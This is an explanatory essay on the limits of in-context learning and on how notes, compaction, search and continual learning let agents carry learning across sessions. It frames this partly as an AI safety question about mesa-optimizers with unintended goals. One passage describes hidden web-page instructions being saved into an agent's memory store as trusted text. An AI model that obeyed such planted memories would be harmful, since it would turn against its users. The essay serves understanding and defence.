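# External memory, harnesses and continual learning as ways around the limits of in-context learning

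## What limits a model that learns only inside its context window?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and, in most products, does not change afterwards. Outer training means all the training that sets those weights before deployment, including any that taught the model to learn from examples. After deployment, new information reaches the model only through its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure windows in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word, and leading models now accept around a million.

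In-context learning is improvement from examples or feedback within one context window, with no change to the model's weights. The post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* gives a simple example in which a prompt lists the capitals of France, England and Spain as questions with one-word answers, then asks about Germany, and the model adds "Berlin" in the same form. This learning lasts only for the session, meaning one run that starts from a fresh context. If someone spends an afternoon correcting a model's habits and starts a new session the next morning, the corrections will be gone unless software around the model stored them and put them back into the context.

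Much recent engineering work on agents (language models that use tools in a loop) goes into such software. How much difference it could make depends on what the model lacks without it. The clearest evidence on that comes from small agents that researchers trained from scratch to learn.

### How outer training produces a learner

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) put a recurrent neural network in a maze. Such a network carries a set of internal activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The network saw the maze from a first-person view, earned 1 point for reaching a target and lost 0.04 points for every step on the way. It then went through the same maze again, with the target in the same place. After the second visit, the researchers cleared the hidden state and drew another maze from a set of 1,000.

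Outer training adjusted the weights to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, summed over both visits, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ slightly discounts later rewards. The two visits together form one episode, meaning the span of behaviour over which training assigns credit (Duan and colleagues call this a trial, and use "episode" for a single visit). An agent that remembers where the target was earns more over the two visits than one that searches from scratch each time, so training favoured weights that turned the hidden state into a working memory. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the activations of the same network.

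The agent then faced 1,000 new mazes with its weights fixed. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first visit and 39.1 on the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second route was no longer than the first. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied considerably. The agent also made a third, fourth and fifth visit, which training had never included, and its routes averaged 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps. It kept most of its improvement but did not improve further, although routes that are already short leave little room to do so.

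Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, built a similar learner by imitation. They recorded the complete training histories of ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, thousands of runs on different tasks, and trained a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to predict each next action from the history before it. The loss was −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where a is the action, h the history so far and o the current observation. Because the recorded agents improved during training, the transformer had to predict that improvement to predict their actions well. On unseen tasks it started with an empty context and got better by trial and error, with no change to its weights. A control network trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore or learn. The first signs of learning appeared when the context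 window held about one attempt at the task, and near-optimal learning needed a window of two to four attempts. Laskin and colleagues name this requirement as the method's main limitation, since most environments of interest have long episodes.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) then scaled up the approach of *RL²* in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained a transformer in a simulated 3D world with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, many with hidden rules about which objects combine into what. The agent had one to six attempts per task in training and up to thirteen in testing, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. On more than 80% of the test tasks, it scored higher on its last attempt when it was given more attempts. On 30 hand-built tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, some of whom had to cope with lag. The agent's memory covered 1,800 timesteps, or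 four minutes of play, and the team cleared it before each new task. People could solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which the agent had almost never encountered in training.

Language models mostly acquired in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* argues on theoretical grounds that a handful of examples is often enough because next-token prediction over a sequence is equivalent to a method of data compression, and so favours simple rules that fit the examples seen so far. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses why the ability emerges only when the training data have certain statistical properties, and why it can fade with further training.

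### The argument that such a learner is bounded

Some AI safety researchers worry that outer training could produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself optimizes for an objective, and that this objective could differ from the training objective. They usually cite human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection produced brains that learn, and within a short time by evolutionary standards, learning was improving human abilities faster than selection was. The expectation that AI will make a similar jump is called the "sharp left turn".

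In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects human evolution as a precedent for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. At a conservative two updates a second, he estimates, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In most animals, all of that learning is lost at death. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 is transmitted, they accumulate learning roughly 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes. Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to ending most animals' enormous waste of learning, and argues that developers who put their computing budget into one large training run have no comparable waste to end.

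Pope was writing about training runs. Applying the same accounting to a model that learns only in its context window gives an argument for expecting little from any goal-seeking the model has learned.

The first limit is how little experience the window holds. If a large training run uses about 15 trillion tokens and the window holds 1 million, a full window gives the model one token for every 15 million it saw in training. At one token a second, a full window would take under twelve days, while 10 trillion tokens would take about 317,000 years, as a commenter under Pope's post calculated.

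The next premise is that nothing a model learns in its context window lasts beyond it. Each session starts from the same weights, whatever the model worked out in the previous one, so learning does not accumulate across sessions.

Finally, the model can update its representation of the current task, but it cannot change its learning procedure, which was fixed during outer training. The maze agent that stopped improving after two visits may be a small example of this limit, as may DeepMind's agent with its blind spot for tools.

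If all this holds, a model with an unintended goal can pursue it using only its weights and one window's worth of experience, and cannot build on earlier attempts. Testing before release also remains informative, because users get the same model that the developer tested. Pope adds that evolution never inspected or corrected what brains learned during a lifetime, whereas developers can intervene as often as they like. People who find the argument convincing therefore treat it as grounds for optimism.

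The argument depends mostly on the premise that nothing survives the session. The fixed learning procedure matters less, because a fixed procedure can still be extremely general. Pope observes that the human brain's architecture barely changed while culture developed rapidly, and that people have never been able to redesign it. By his own account, then, early humans were held back by losing knowledge, not by their fixed learning procedure. The loss of information between sessions is also the limit that an engineer can most easily remove, by saving the information to a file.

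### What the ratio of 1 to 15 million measures

The amount of data a process learns from doesn't by itself determine its optimization power, which is how far it moves outcomes towards some target. That also depends on how much each piece of data accomplishes. Outer training starts from random weights and has to learn everything from its data, including how to learn in context, while a model in a session starts with all of that already learned. Duan and colleagues make the same point about video games. The learning systems of the time needed nearly 40 days of play to master an Atari game that a person mastered in two hours, and they attribute the gap largely to the lack of a good prior.

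The gap between training and memory is even larger for DeepMind's agent than for the language model. The agent trained for 100 billion steps and remembered 1,800, a ratio of about 56 million to 1 if a training step equals a timestep of experience. It still picked up new tasks in minutes. Laskin and colleagues found that their transformer needed less data on a new task than the algorithms it had imitated, although those algorithms performed slightly better with enough practice.

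The experiments in *RL²* also show where a learner of this kind falls behind. Duan and colleagues tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts, and on random decision problems with ten states. They compared it with methods mathematicians had designed for such problems.

| Total reward in Duan and colleagues | Random choice | Best designed method | RL² |
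|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random decision problem, 10 rounds | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random decision problem, 100 rounds | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

The trained learner matched or beat the designed methods when it had little experience to go on, but lost that advantage when it had a lot. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to copy the best bandit method directly, and the copy performed as well as the original. So the network had the capacity to do well on long runs, but the outer training, reinforcement learning over long episodes, had failed to find the right weights. Better outer training could shrink the shortfall.

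ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, is the closest thing to a test of learning from few attempts for current language models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The context window doesn't account for all of this performance. The software developer Simon Willison points out (Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*) that Astra achieved the headline score of 99.9% with a harness, the software around the model, that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ratio of 1 to 15 million leaves room for only trivial learning.

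Some abilities may still require a large amount of learning. Another commenter under Pope's post has the intuition that a person who spends a week on a problem is permanently more capable afterwards, and that no sequence of sights and sounds could give anyone a deep understanding of chemistry in ten minutes. The commenter suspects that learning in weights can do things that learning in a context window cannot. No experiment supports this, and a million tokens is much more than ten minutes' worth of material. But the worry is about knowledge that has to build up in layers, and tests made of short tasks would not detect its absence.

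### How well a model uses a full window

A model may not use information even when it fits in the context window. In *RL²*, the agent occasionally found the target and then searched for it again on the second visit, even in the small mazes.

Language models have a related weakness that engineers call context rot. As the window fills, the model recalls its contents less accurately. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, written around the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, traces the problem to two causes. First, every token in a transformer can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and a million-token window has a trillion pairs. Second, training data contain far more short sequences than long ones, so models get little practice at connecting distant passages. Anthropic describes the loss of precision as gradual and expected the problem to affect windows of every size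 for the foreseeable future.

On the narrowest version of the task the picture has since changed a great deal. OpenAI's MRCR test hides eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. OpenAI reports these scores:

| Length of text | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000–1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

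The older model lost almost 18 points between the two bands, while Astra lost under 4. Willison thinks OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems of long context. But OpenAI reported these numbers itself, from its own test, and included no scores for competitors' models in its table. Each number is the best result at any effort setting.

A retrieval test is also easier than real work because the question specifies what to look for. An agent several hundred thousand tokens into a debugging job has to realise, unprompted, that a failure from hours ago bears on the line it is about to change, and it may have to combine that failure with a dozen other details. Anthropic lists long-range reasoning separately from retrieval among the abilities that lose precision, and even a near-perfect MRCR score does not measure it. The test also gives the model only one attempt, so a model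 could score 100% without getting better at anything during the session.

It also stops at a million tokens. The announcement with Astra's scores introduces a feature for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that keeps notes and makes earlier context windows searchable once the current one is full. OpenAI built it because the usual remedy, compressing the history into a summary, can omit why an earlier fix failed.

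## What would turn such a learner into a long-horizon optimizer?

A long-horizon optimizer directs its choices across many sessions towards one aim, uses feedback to get better at achieving it, and gives up present results for better ones later. Saving notes to a file lets an agent keep information between sessions, but that isn't enough to make it a long-horizon optimizer, because it may fail to use the notes or use them for unrelated tasks.

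### Two places to store what an agent learns

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional work for agents, describe learning during deployment with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and the state s is everything the agent keeps outside them, such as notes, saved procedures and standing instructions. The experience e is everything the agent can learn from at step n, including records of its actions, the results its tools returned, and any rewards or corrections. U is the procedure that turns the old weights, old state and new experience into new weights and a new state.

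With fixed weights, only s changes, so U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′). Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests, and they fail because the database isn't running. The agent adds "start the database first" to its notes for the next session. The failed run is e, the updated notes are s′, and θ is unchanged. If a developer instead trained the model on the failure, θ would change.

Most methods now in use can be classified by whether they change s or θ. External memory, written reflections on mistakes and libraries of saved skills all change s, while fine-tuning changes θ. Test-time training, which runs a training step on the current input, can change the weights or a separate adaptive memory. Giving a model more time to think about a question changes neither s nor θ, unless the agent saves what it worked out.

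Continual learning means making lasting updates during deployment, to weights or to external state, that add useful abilities without destroying old ones. An effective continual learner keeps making these updates, gains useful knowledge and skills from them without needing thousands of examples of each lesson, and avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new ruins its performance on something old. Agents can do each of these to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a coding agent that reads a file of project rules at the start of every session already has a weak form of continual learning.

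None of the three marks concerns what the agent is trying to achieve. Zhao and colleagues also rank continual learners in five tiers, mostly by how much of their own learning they direct. At the first tier, fixed rules determine what the agent saves and when. At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within one family of tasks, and at the third it does so in unfamiliar domains. At the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a research problem it has been given. It chooses its own research goals only at the fifth. Zhao and colleagues put the memory features of Claude Cowork and Codex at the first tier, with early signs of the second. An agent could therefore reach the fourth tier with people still setting all its goals.

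### Four conditions

A long-horizon optimizer has to meet four conditions:

- Persistence: state from one session is available in the next.
- Improvement: later results are better because of earlier feedback.
- A common aim: one aim directs the agent's choices across sessions.
- Investment: the agent accepts a worse result now for a better one in a later session.

Persistence is the easiest to establish, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't show an agent has become more capable. It can also come from outside the agent's memory. An agent that edits a codebase will find its edits there the next day even if someone has deleted its notes. Zhao and colleagues count such records as part of the environment and reserve s for what the harness retains. This distinction matters when trying to determine what the memory itself contributed.

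An agent's scores can rise without the agent improving, either because the tasks became easier or because it found its earlier half-finished work on the disk. To rule out these explanations, researchers can compare the agent with a stateless baseline, which is the same agent with its memory wiped between tasks. The difference in score is the gain. A positive gain shows that the memory helped, though some of the help may come from stored facts rather than from feedback on earlier attempts.

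An agent can get better at many tasks without having an aim that spans them. An assistant that books flights on Monday and repairs spreadsheets on Tuesday may improve at both while working only on the current request in each session. Adding up its results doesn't give it such an aim. Zhao and colleagues score agents on the number of levels they pass across 120 tasks, but an agent that tried only to pass its current level would also get a total score.

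We can tell that an agent is investing in a later session only when helping that session hurts the current one. If writing good notes takes no time, an agent that writes them gives nothing up. An agent is investing if it spends half its time mapping a codebase and accepts missing today's deadline because the map will speed up next week's work. But if its instructions required the map, the user made that trade and the agent only carried it out.

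| | Persistence | Improvement | Common aim | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Yes | Only if a reader acts on it | No | No |
| Skill library | Yes | Yes, where a saved skill fits a later task | No | No |
| Human employee | Yes | Usually | Usually | Often |

A skill library is a collection of procedures, often short programs, that an agent has saved for reuse. It can make an agent much better at its work, but the agent can use it for any task, and nothing in the library favors one task over another. A human employee typically meets all four conditions. She remembers last week, does better after criticism, works towards a product launch for a year, and accepts a slow first month in order to learn the firm's systems. Her aim may be the launch or a promotion, since the conditions require only that some aim connects the sessions, no matter whose it is.

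### A worked example with ten options

The bandit problem on which Duan and colleagues tested their network can show how much persistence could help an agent that uses it well. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each with an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. It makes 100 choices in each session for 100 sessions, and the averages never change. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) measures performance by regret, which is the reward the agent would have earned by always choosing the best option minus the reward it did earn.

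With K options and n trials, even the best strategy has a worst-case regret that grows like √(nK). If the agent divides its trials evenly, it tries each option n/K times, and its estimate of each option's average reward is off by about √(K/n). If the best option is better than the others by only about that much, the agent can't reliably identify it. It may then lose about √(K/n) on each of n trials, for a total of n × √(K/n) = √(nK).

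If the harness wipes the agent's memory after every session, the agent faces a 100-trial problem 100 times, and its total worst-case regret is about 100 × √(100 × 10), or 3,160. If the memory persists, the agent faces a single problem of 10,000 trials, and its worst-case regret is about √(10,000 × 10), or 316. Both figures ignore constant factors, so their ratio matters more than their size. The ratio is the square root of the number of sessions, here √100 = 10.

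The comparison sets each agent's worst case against the other's, and these are different sets of options. For the agent with no memory, the hardest case is a best option that leads by about 0.32. For the agent that remembers, it is a lead of about 0.03. To compare them on the same options, one can use two limits. No agent can lose more than the lead multiplied by the number of trials. And Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a strategy called MOSS whose regret, when the best option leads by Δ, is at most about (K/Δ) × ln(nΔ²/K), or √(nK) if that is smaller. Again ignoring constants, the limits come out as follows:

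| Lead of the best option | Regret, memory wiped | Regret, memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 3,160 | 146 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 230 |
| 0.03 | 316 | 316 |

When the best option has a large lead, memory helps by much more than a factor of ten, because the agent identifies that option early and can use it in the remaining sessions. With a lead of 0.03, even 10,000 trials are barely enough to identify the best option, so an agent with full memory does little better than one without any. Memory helps most with lessons that an agent can't learn reliably in one session, or would have to relearn in each, but can learn easily over many.

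The memory that earns this advantage is tiny. A standard rule called UCB, for upper confidence bound, picks the option with the highest value of

x̄ + √(α ln t / 2T)

where x̄ is the option's average payout so far, T is the number of times the agent has chosen it, t is the number of the current trial, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for options that the agent has seldom tried. To apply the rule, the agent's note has to hold a count and an average for each option, 20 numbers in all, since the counts add up to the number of trials. After each trial the agent adds 1 to a count and adjusts an average, and those two steps are the whole of U. It can then delete the record of the trial. UCB's guarantee is worse than √(nK) by a factor of √ln n, about 3 in this example, and MOSS is a refinement that removes this factor.

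The example assumes that payouts stay stable, which often isn't true of real work. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also cover the opposite extreme, in which an opponent sets the payouts at every step. A rule called Exp3 chooses at random, favoring options that have done well, and needs only one running total per option. Its regret is at most √(2nK ln K), or about 680 here. But regret is still measured against the best single option over the whole run. If the best option changes every few sessions, an agent could stay within this bound and still earn far less than one that adapted to the changes.

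These figures also assume that the agent uses its note as well as the best known rules would, which a language model might not do. Duan and colleagues' network did worse than such rules on long runs, even though it kept its memory throughout.

### Where investment enters the example

With ten trials left in the first session, the agent knows that option A gives 0.6 points on average. It has hardly tried option B, which has a 90% chance of averaging 0.5 points and a 10% chance of averaging 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.53. Spending all ten trials on B earns 0.7 fewer points on average than staying with A, and the session then ends before the agent can use what it has learned. An agent that counts only this session's points should therefore stay with A.

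If the agent also counts the later sessions, 9,900 trials remain. If B turns out to yield 0.8, switching to it would add 0.2 points per trial, or 1,980 in total. A 10% chance of that gain is worth up to 198 points, against a loss of 0.7. The two agents have the same memory and the same knowledge of the options, and differ only in whether they count results beyond the session.

The same case can be used to test whether an agent tries B to benefit later sessions or just habitually tries unfamiliar options. If it still spends those ten trials on B after learning that its notes will be deleted at the end of the session, it isn't doing so for the later sessions. If it tests B only when the notes will survive and otherwise stays with A, the later sessions are affecting its choice.

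A UCB program that keeps its 20 numbers between sessions arguably meets all four conditions on its ten-option task. Its state persists, it improves with feedback, all its choices serve total payout, and its bonus term makes it pick options with lower expected payouts in order to learn about them. Its designers made that trade between present and future when they chose the formula, but the program's behaviour still fits the condition. Nobody has reason to fear the program, because it can only pick one of ten options. Whether a system that meets the conditions is capable or dangerous therefore depends on how wide a range of actions and aims they hold over.

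### Lessons that do not fit in a short note

The ten-option problem needs unusually little memory, but many jobs require an agent to remember many separate facts. An agent that serves 500 customers with unrelated preferences needs about 500 entries, which can't be summarized in 20 numbers but still fit in a manageable file. In harder cases, the final lesson is short, but the agent has to store far more information to learn it.

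*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proved this for a problem called parity learning. The learner has to find a hidden string of n zeros and ones. Each example lists a random set of positions and whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. If the hidden string is 1011 and the example lists positions 1, 2 and 4, the digits there are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is "even". One example typically doesn't determine any single digit, and averaging the examples doesn't help. The learner has to keep whole examples until it has enough to solve together, like simultaneous equations.

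*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) explains that a learner with room for about (n + 1)² bits can learn a string of n binary digits from roughly n + 1 examples. Raz proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For a string of 1,000 digits, which itself takes up 125 bytes, the larger amount of memory is about 125 kilobytes and Raz's threshold is 5 kilobytes, or about 5,000 characters of plain text.

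Suppose an agent sees one example per session and carries only a note from each session to the next. If the note can hold 125 kilobytes, the agent can find the string in about a thousand sessions. If the harness limits the note to two pages, the theorem applies, and a better model will not help because the proof covers every possible learning method. The limit would also disappear if a single session contained a thousand examples, since the agent could then solve the problem inside its context window and write down only the answer.

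Parity learning is an artificial problem, but *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) found a similar pattern in a more general setting. The learner goes through k tasks in order, each a source of labelled data, and must end up accurate on all of them. The paper proves that in the worst case the learner needs memory on the order of kdb/ε bits, where b is the size of one data point, ε is the error allowed, and d measures how varied the possible rules are. A single rule fits all k tasks and takes only about db bits to write down, but the learner can't discard the details of early tasks because it doesn't know which details a later task will make important.

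That result is also about the worst case. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems with this property and don't claim that ordinary work belongs to it. They also found that going through the tasks more than once reduces the memory required. With c passes, it falls to roughly (k/ε)^(2/c) × db, apart from factors that grow slowly. For 100 tasks and an allowed error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000, and eight passes reduce (k/ε)^(2/c) to 10.

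Unlike a person, who can't relive last year, an agent that keeps full logs can reread them. Disk space is cheap, so the logs can be long even when the context window is small. On each pass, the agent can look for details that seemed irrelevant the first time. An agent that keeps only a summary of each session can't do this, because it can't recover the details the summary left out.

### What memory allows a model to compute

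External memory also expands what a model can compute in principle. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that a model which reads texts of limited length, and always gives the same reply to the same text, is equivalent to a finite automaton. It has only finitely many possible states, so there are computations it can't perform on inputs of arbitrary length. Schuurmans proved that reading from and writing to an unlimited external memory removes this restriction.

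The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, given the right starting tape, so it can carry out any computation a computer can. Schuurmans chose a very small universal machine with 15 internal states and two symbols. He stored the tape in an external memory, along with one prompt for each state.

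At each step, a simple program fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the prompt to use next. For example, if the machine is in its first state and reads a 0, the model has to reply with a 0, a move to the right and the second state's prompt. The program stores these values and the cycle repeats until the machine halts. Schuurmans kept the program too simple to be universal by itself, so that it couldn't be the source of the whole system's power.

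Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state acts the same way on both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans gave all 29 to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, with randomness turned off and its weights unchanged. The model answered every one correctly. The machine never produces any other prompt, so those 29 answers complete the proof.

The result shows little about learning, because the model didn't learn anything. Schuurmans wrote the prompts by hand, and the model only had to follow simple if-then instructions. Some other models failed even at this, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if, then, else". Universality also doesn't depend on how long a computation takes or how many examples a learner needs. A universal machine can run an excellent learning method or a terrible one, and someone or something still has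 to find the excellent one. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later extended the result to a language model with no external memory, if the model can generate text without limit, so universality doesn't separate agents that keep notes from agents that don't.

The argument that in-context learning is bounded assumes that outer training permanently fixes the learning procedure, and the result does weaken that premise. If a model with fixed weights can carry out any procedure in its memory, part of U can be stored in s. An agent might save a short program that applies the UCB rule, and from then on explore more efficiently than it would by its own judgement. Zhao and colleagues' framework allows for this, since revised learning procedures in s can change how the next update works. They use "recursive self-improvement" to mean lasting changes that make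 further improvement better, and distinguish it from accumulating knowledge about tasks. Schuurmans's proof guarantees that a model could run such a procedure if it had one, but experiments would have to show whether an agent would write a good one or recognise that it was good.

Universality also has no bearing on aims. The same 29 prompts let the machine play chess or calculate a payroll, depending on the starting tape. If an agent built this way pursued an aim across sessions, that aim would have to come from the contents of its memory or from the training that set its weights.

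## How do notes, compaction and retrieval carry work past the context window?

Most of the state that agents keep outside their weights is text. The context window can hold only part of it, so the harness needs a way to choose what the model sees next. To compare the methods, suppose a coding agent with a 200,000-token window has to move an online shop to a new payment provider, a job that takes several days.

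In the first hour, the user mentions that receipts must keep their format because the accounting software reads them. The agent then tries to fix a timeout by resending the payment request, and a test shows that this charges the customer twice. Meanwhile, it opens dozens of files and test logs, which soon fill most of the window. It can reopen the files at any time. The instruction and the failed fix take up perhaps a hundred tokens, but the agent will need both on the third day.

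Whether those hundred tokens survive depends on who or what chooses the text to keep:

| Method | Who decides what to keep | Form | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest text | A fixed rule | Recent transcript, word for word | Everything before the cut |
| Clearing tool results | A fixed rule | Transcript with placeholders | Old file contents and logs, unless it can fetch them again |
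| Compaction | A model, following a prompt | A summary or an encrypted item | Whatever the summary omits |
| Memory directory | The agent, as it works | Files | Whatever it didn't write down |
| Search | Nobody in advance, because the harness stores everything | Full log | Whatever its searches miss |
| Skill library | The agent, usually after a check | Programs or instructions | The circumstances behind the skill |
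| Progress file | The agent, in a layout set by the harness | Checklist and log | Most of the reasoning behind the work |
| Offline memory review | A model, in a separate run | A new set of notes | Details it merges or drops |

### When the window first fills

The simplest harness deletes the oldest messages until the rest fit in the context window. In the payment job, the instruction about receipts would be among the first deleted, because users tend to state their requirements early. A harness can pin the opening request to the top of the window, but the agent would still lose the record of the failed fix.

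Clearing tool results is more selective. It replaces a tool's old output with a short placeholder but keeps the record that the agent used the tool, according to *Context engineering*, Isabella He's (2026) guide for developers who use Anthropic's models. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The payment agent would lose the text of the files it read in the first hour but keep the record of which files it read. Clearing doesn't remove the user's messages or the agent's own comments, so the receipts instruction and any remark about the double charge would remain.

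Clearing old tool results works well when they take up most of the context window. In the guide's main example, a research agent reads eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, which together would overflow a 200,000-token window. The agent can reread an article after it is cleared, but some tool results can't be recovered. For example, once a coding agent has rewritten the payment code, running the old test again won't reproduce the original failure, so developers can exempt particular tools from clearing.

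Clearing doesn't help when the conversation itself grows too long. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter summary or encoded state. In Anthropic's API, it starts at 150,000 tokens by default and covers the whole transcript, including the user's messages and any earlier summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and discards redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

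A good summary of the payment job would include the line "resending the request charges the customer twice". A poorer one might read "tried to fix the timeout, without success". An agent working from the second summary would know that a fix failed but not why, so it might try resending after a longer delay, which could also charge the customer twice. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can remove details that turn out to matter only later. It advises developers to start with a prompt that captures everything relevant, test it on records of complicated jobs, and then trim what the summaries don't need.

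Losses from compaction add up because each summary replaces the one before. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Real summaries may do better, since a detail that has survived several rounds probably looks important.

### Notes the agent writes for itself

*MemGPT* (2023), by Charles Packer and colleagues, treated the context window like a computer's main memory and external storage like its disk. When the window was nearly full, the harness warned the model, which could then save important information by calling a function. The harness then replaced older messages in the window with a summary, but the model could still search the originals later. This design combined compaction, notes and retrieval, which most current products offer as separate features.

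Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a similar system that uses ordinary files. The model can issue commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a memory directory, and to insert text into them. The developer's application carries out each command, so the developer can keep the files on a disk or in a database they control. Anthropic's API automatically instructs the model to check the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment.

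In the payment job, the agent would create a file about the new provider and record the double charge there soon after discovering it. If compaction later drops the detail, the agent can read the file again. For long jobs, Anthropic suggests using both compaction to keep the context window small and memory files to store information that has to survive.

The agent still has to decide what is worth writing down before it knows what comes next. *The components of agent memory*, the article that presents Anthropic's later experiments, describes this problem. An agent that considers the receipt format minor may never write it down. Some researchers now train models to manage their own memory, but the products described here rely mostly on instructions.

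Notes can record lessons as well as progress. In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues had a model attempt a task, receive feedback and write a short explanation of what had gone wrong. The harness added the explanation to the prompt for the next attempt. With this method, the payment agent might add to its "timeout still open" note that it had assumed a timed-out payment had failed, and that it should check the payment's status before trying again.

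Anthropic's hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, organises such files into memory stores. A store appears to the agent as an ordinary directory, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide to the beta version. It can hold up to 2,000 files of 100 kilobytes each, or about 25,000 tokens per file. A full store would contain around 50 million tokens, 250 times the payment agent's window. For most jobs, the agent is much more likely to overlook a file than to run out of space.

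Every change to a file creates a permanent version. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that an audit log shows which agent and session wrote each memory, and that developers can restore an earlier version or remove sensitive content from the history. If the payment agent overwrites its warning about double charges, a developer can find the session where that happened and restore the warning.

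Versions matter partly because an attacker may be able to write to the store. If the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, it may follow them and save malicious text, which it will treat as trusted memory in later sessions. Anthropic therefore recommends read-only access for any store that the agent doesn't need to change.

### Searching the record

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes storing a full log of each session outside the context window to avoid choosing in advance what to keep. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, and process it before passing it to the model.

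On the third day, the payment agent hits the timeout again. With a full log, it can search for "timeout" and read the original test output, which shows the double charge, even if its summary and notes left the double charge out. The log keeps everything, but the agent has to realise that it should search and choose search terms that find the right passage.

*Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, made the search automatic. The researchers put 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town and recorded each character's experiences in a long list. To decide what a character should remember at a given moment, the harness scored every entry:

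score = recency + importance + relevance

The terms for recency, importance and relevance each ranged from 0 to 1. Recency fell steadily with the time since the character last recalled the entry. The model rated an entry's importance when storing it, and gave a breakup a higher rating than eating breakfast. The harness measured relevance by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then put the entries with the highest combined scores into the prompt.

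This kind of search would probably find the failed fix, since both the old entry and the new problem concern timeouts. It might miss the instruction about receipts if the agent is about to rename a database field. The change would alter every receipt, but the task doesn't resemble a message about accounting software. The search could still find the message if the model had rated it as highly important at the time.

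Many coding agents now run their own searches. They keep file paths, saved queries or links in the window and load the contents when needed, which Anthropic calls a "just in time" approach. Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions, CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session and finds other files with search commands. This avoids relying on an index that may be out of date, but it takes longer than looking up prepared material, and an agent without good guidance can waste much of its window on searches that find nothing useful.

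The Codex feature that OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra combines notes with search. Astra's notes build up from one context window to the next without repeated compression, and it can search old messages and tool output for requirements or test results that the notes don't contain. OpenAI launched the feature as an experimental option and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

According to *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026), an unofficial guide to the software, the model in the experimental mode sees how much of its token budget remains and can start a new window before the old one is full. This reset produces no summary, and the new window begins with the initial instructions and active files. An agent that has spent 100,000 tokens on a mistaken theory about the timeout could use the reset to clear that theory from its context. Without good notes or a successful search,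 though, it would also lose access to everything it had learned.

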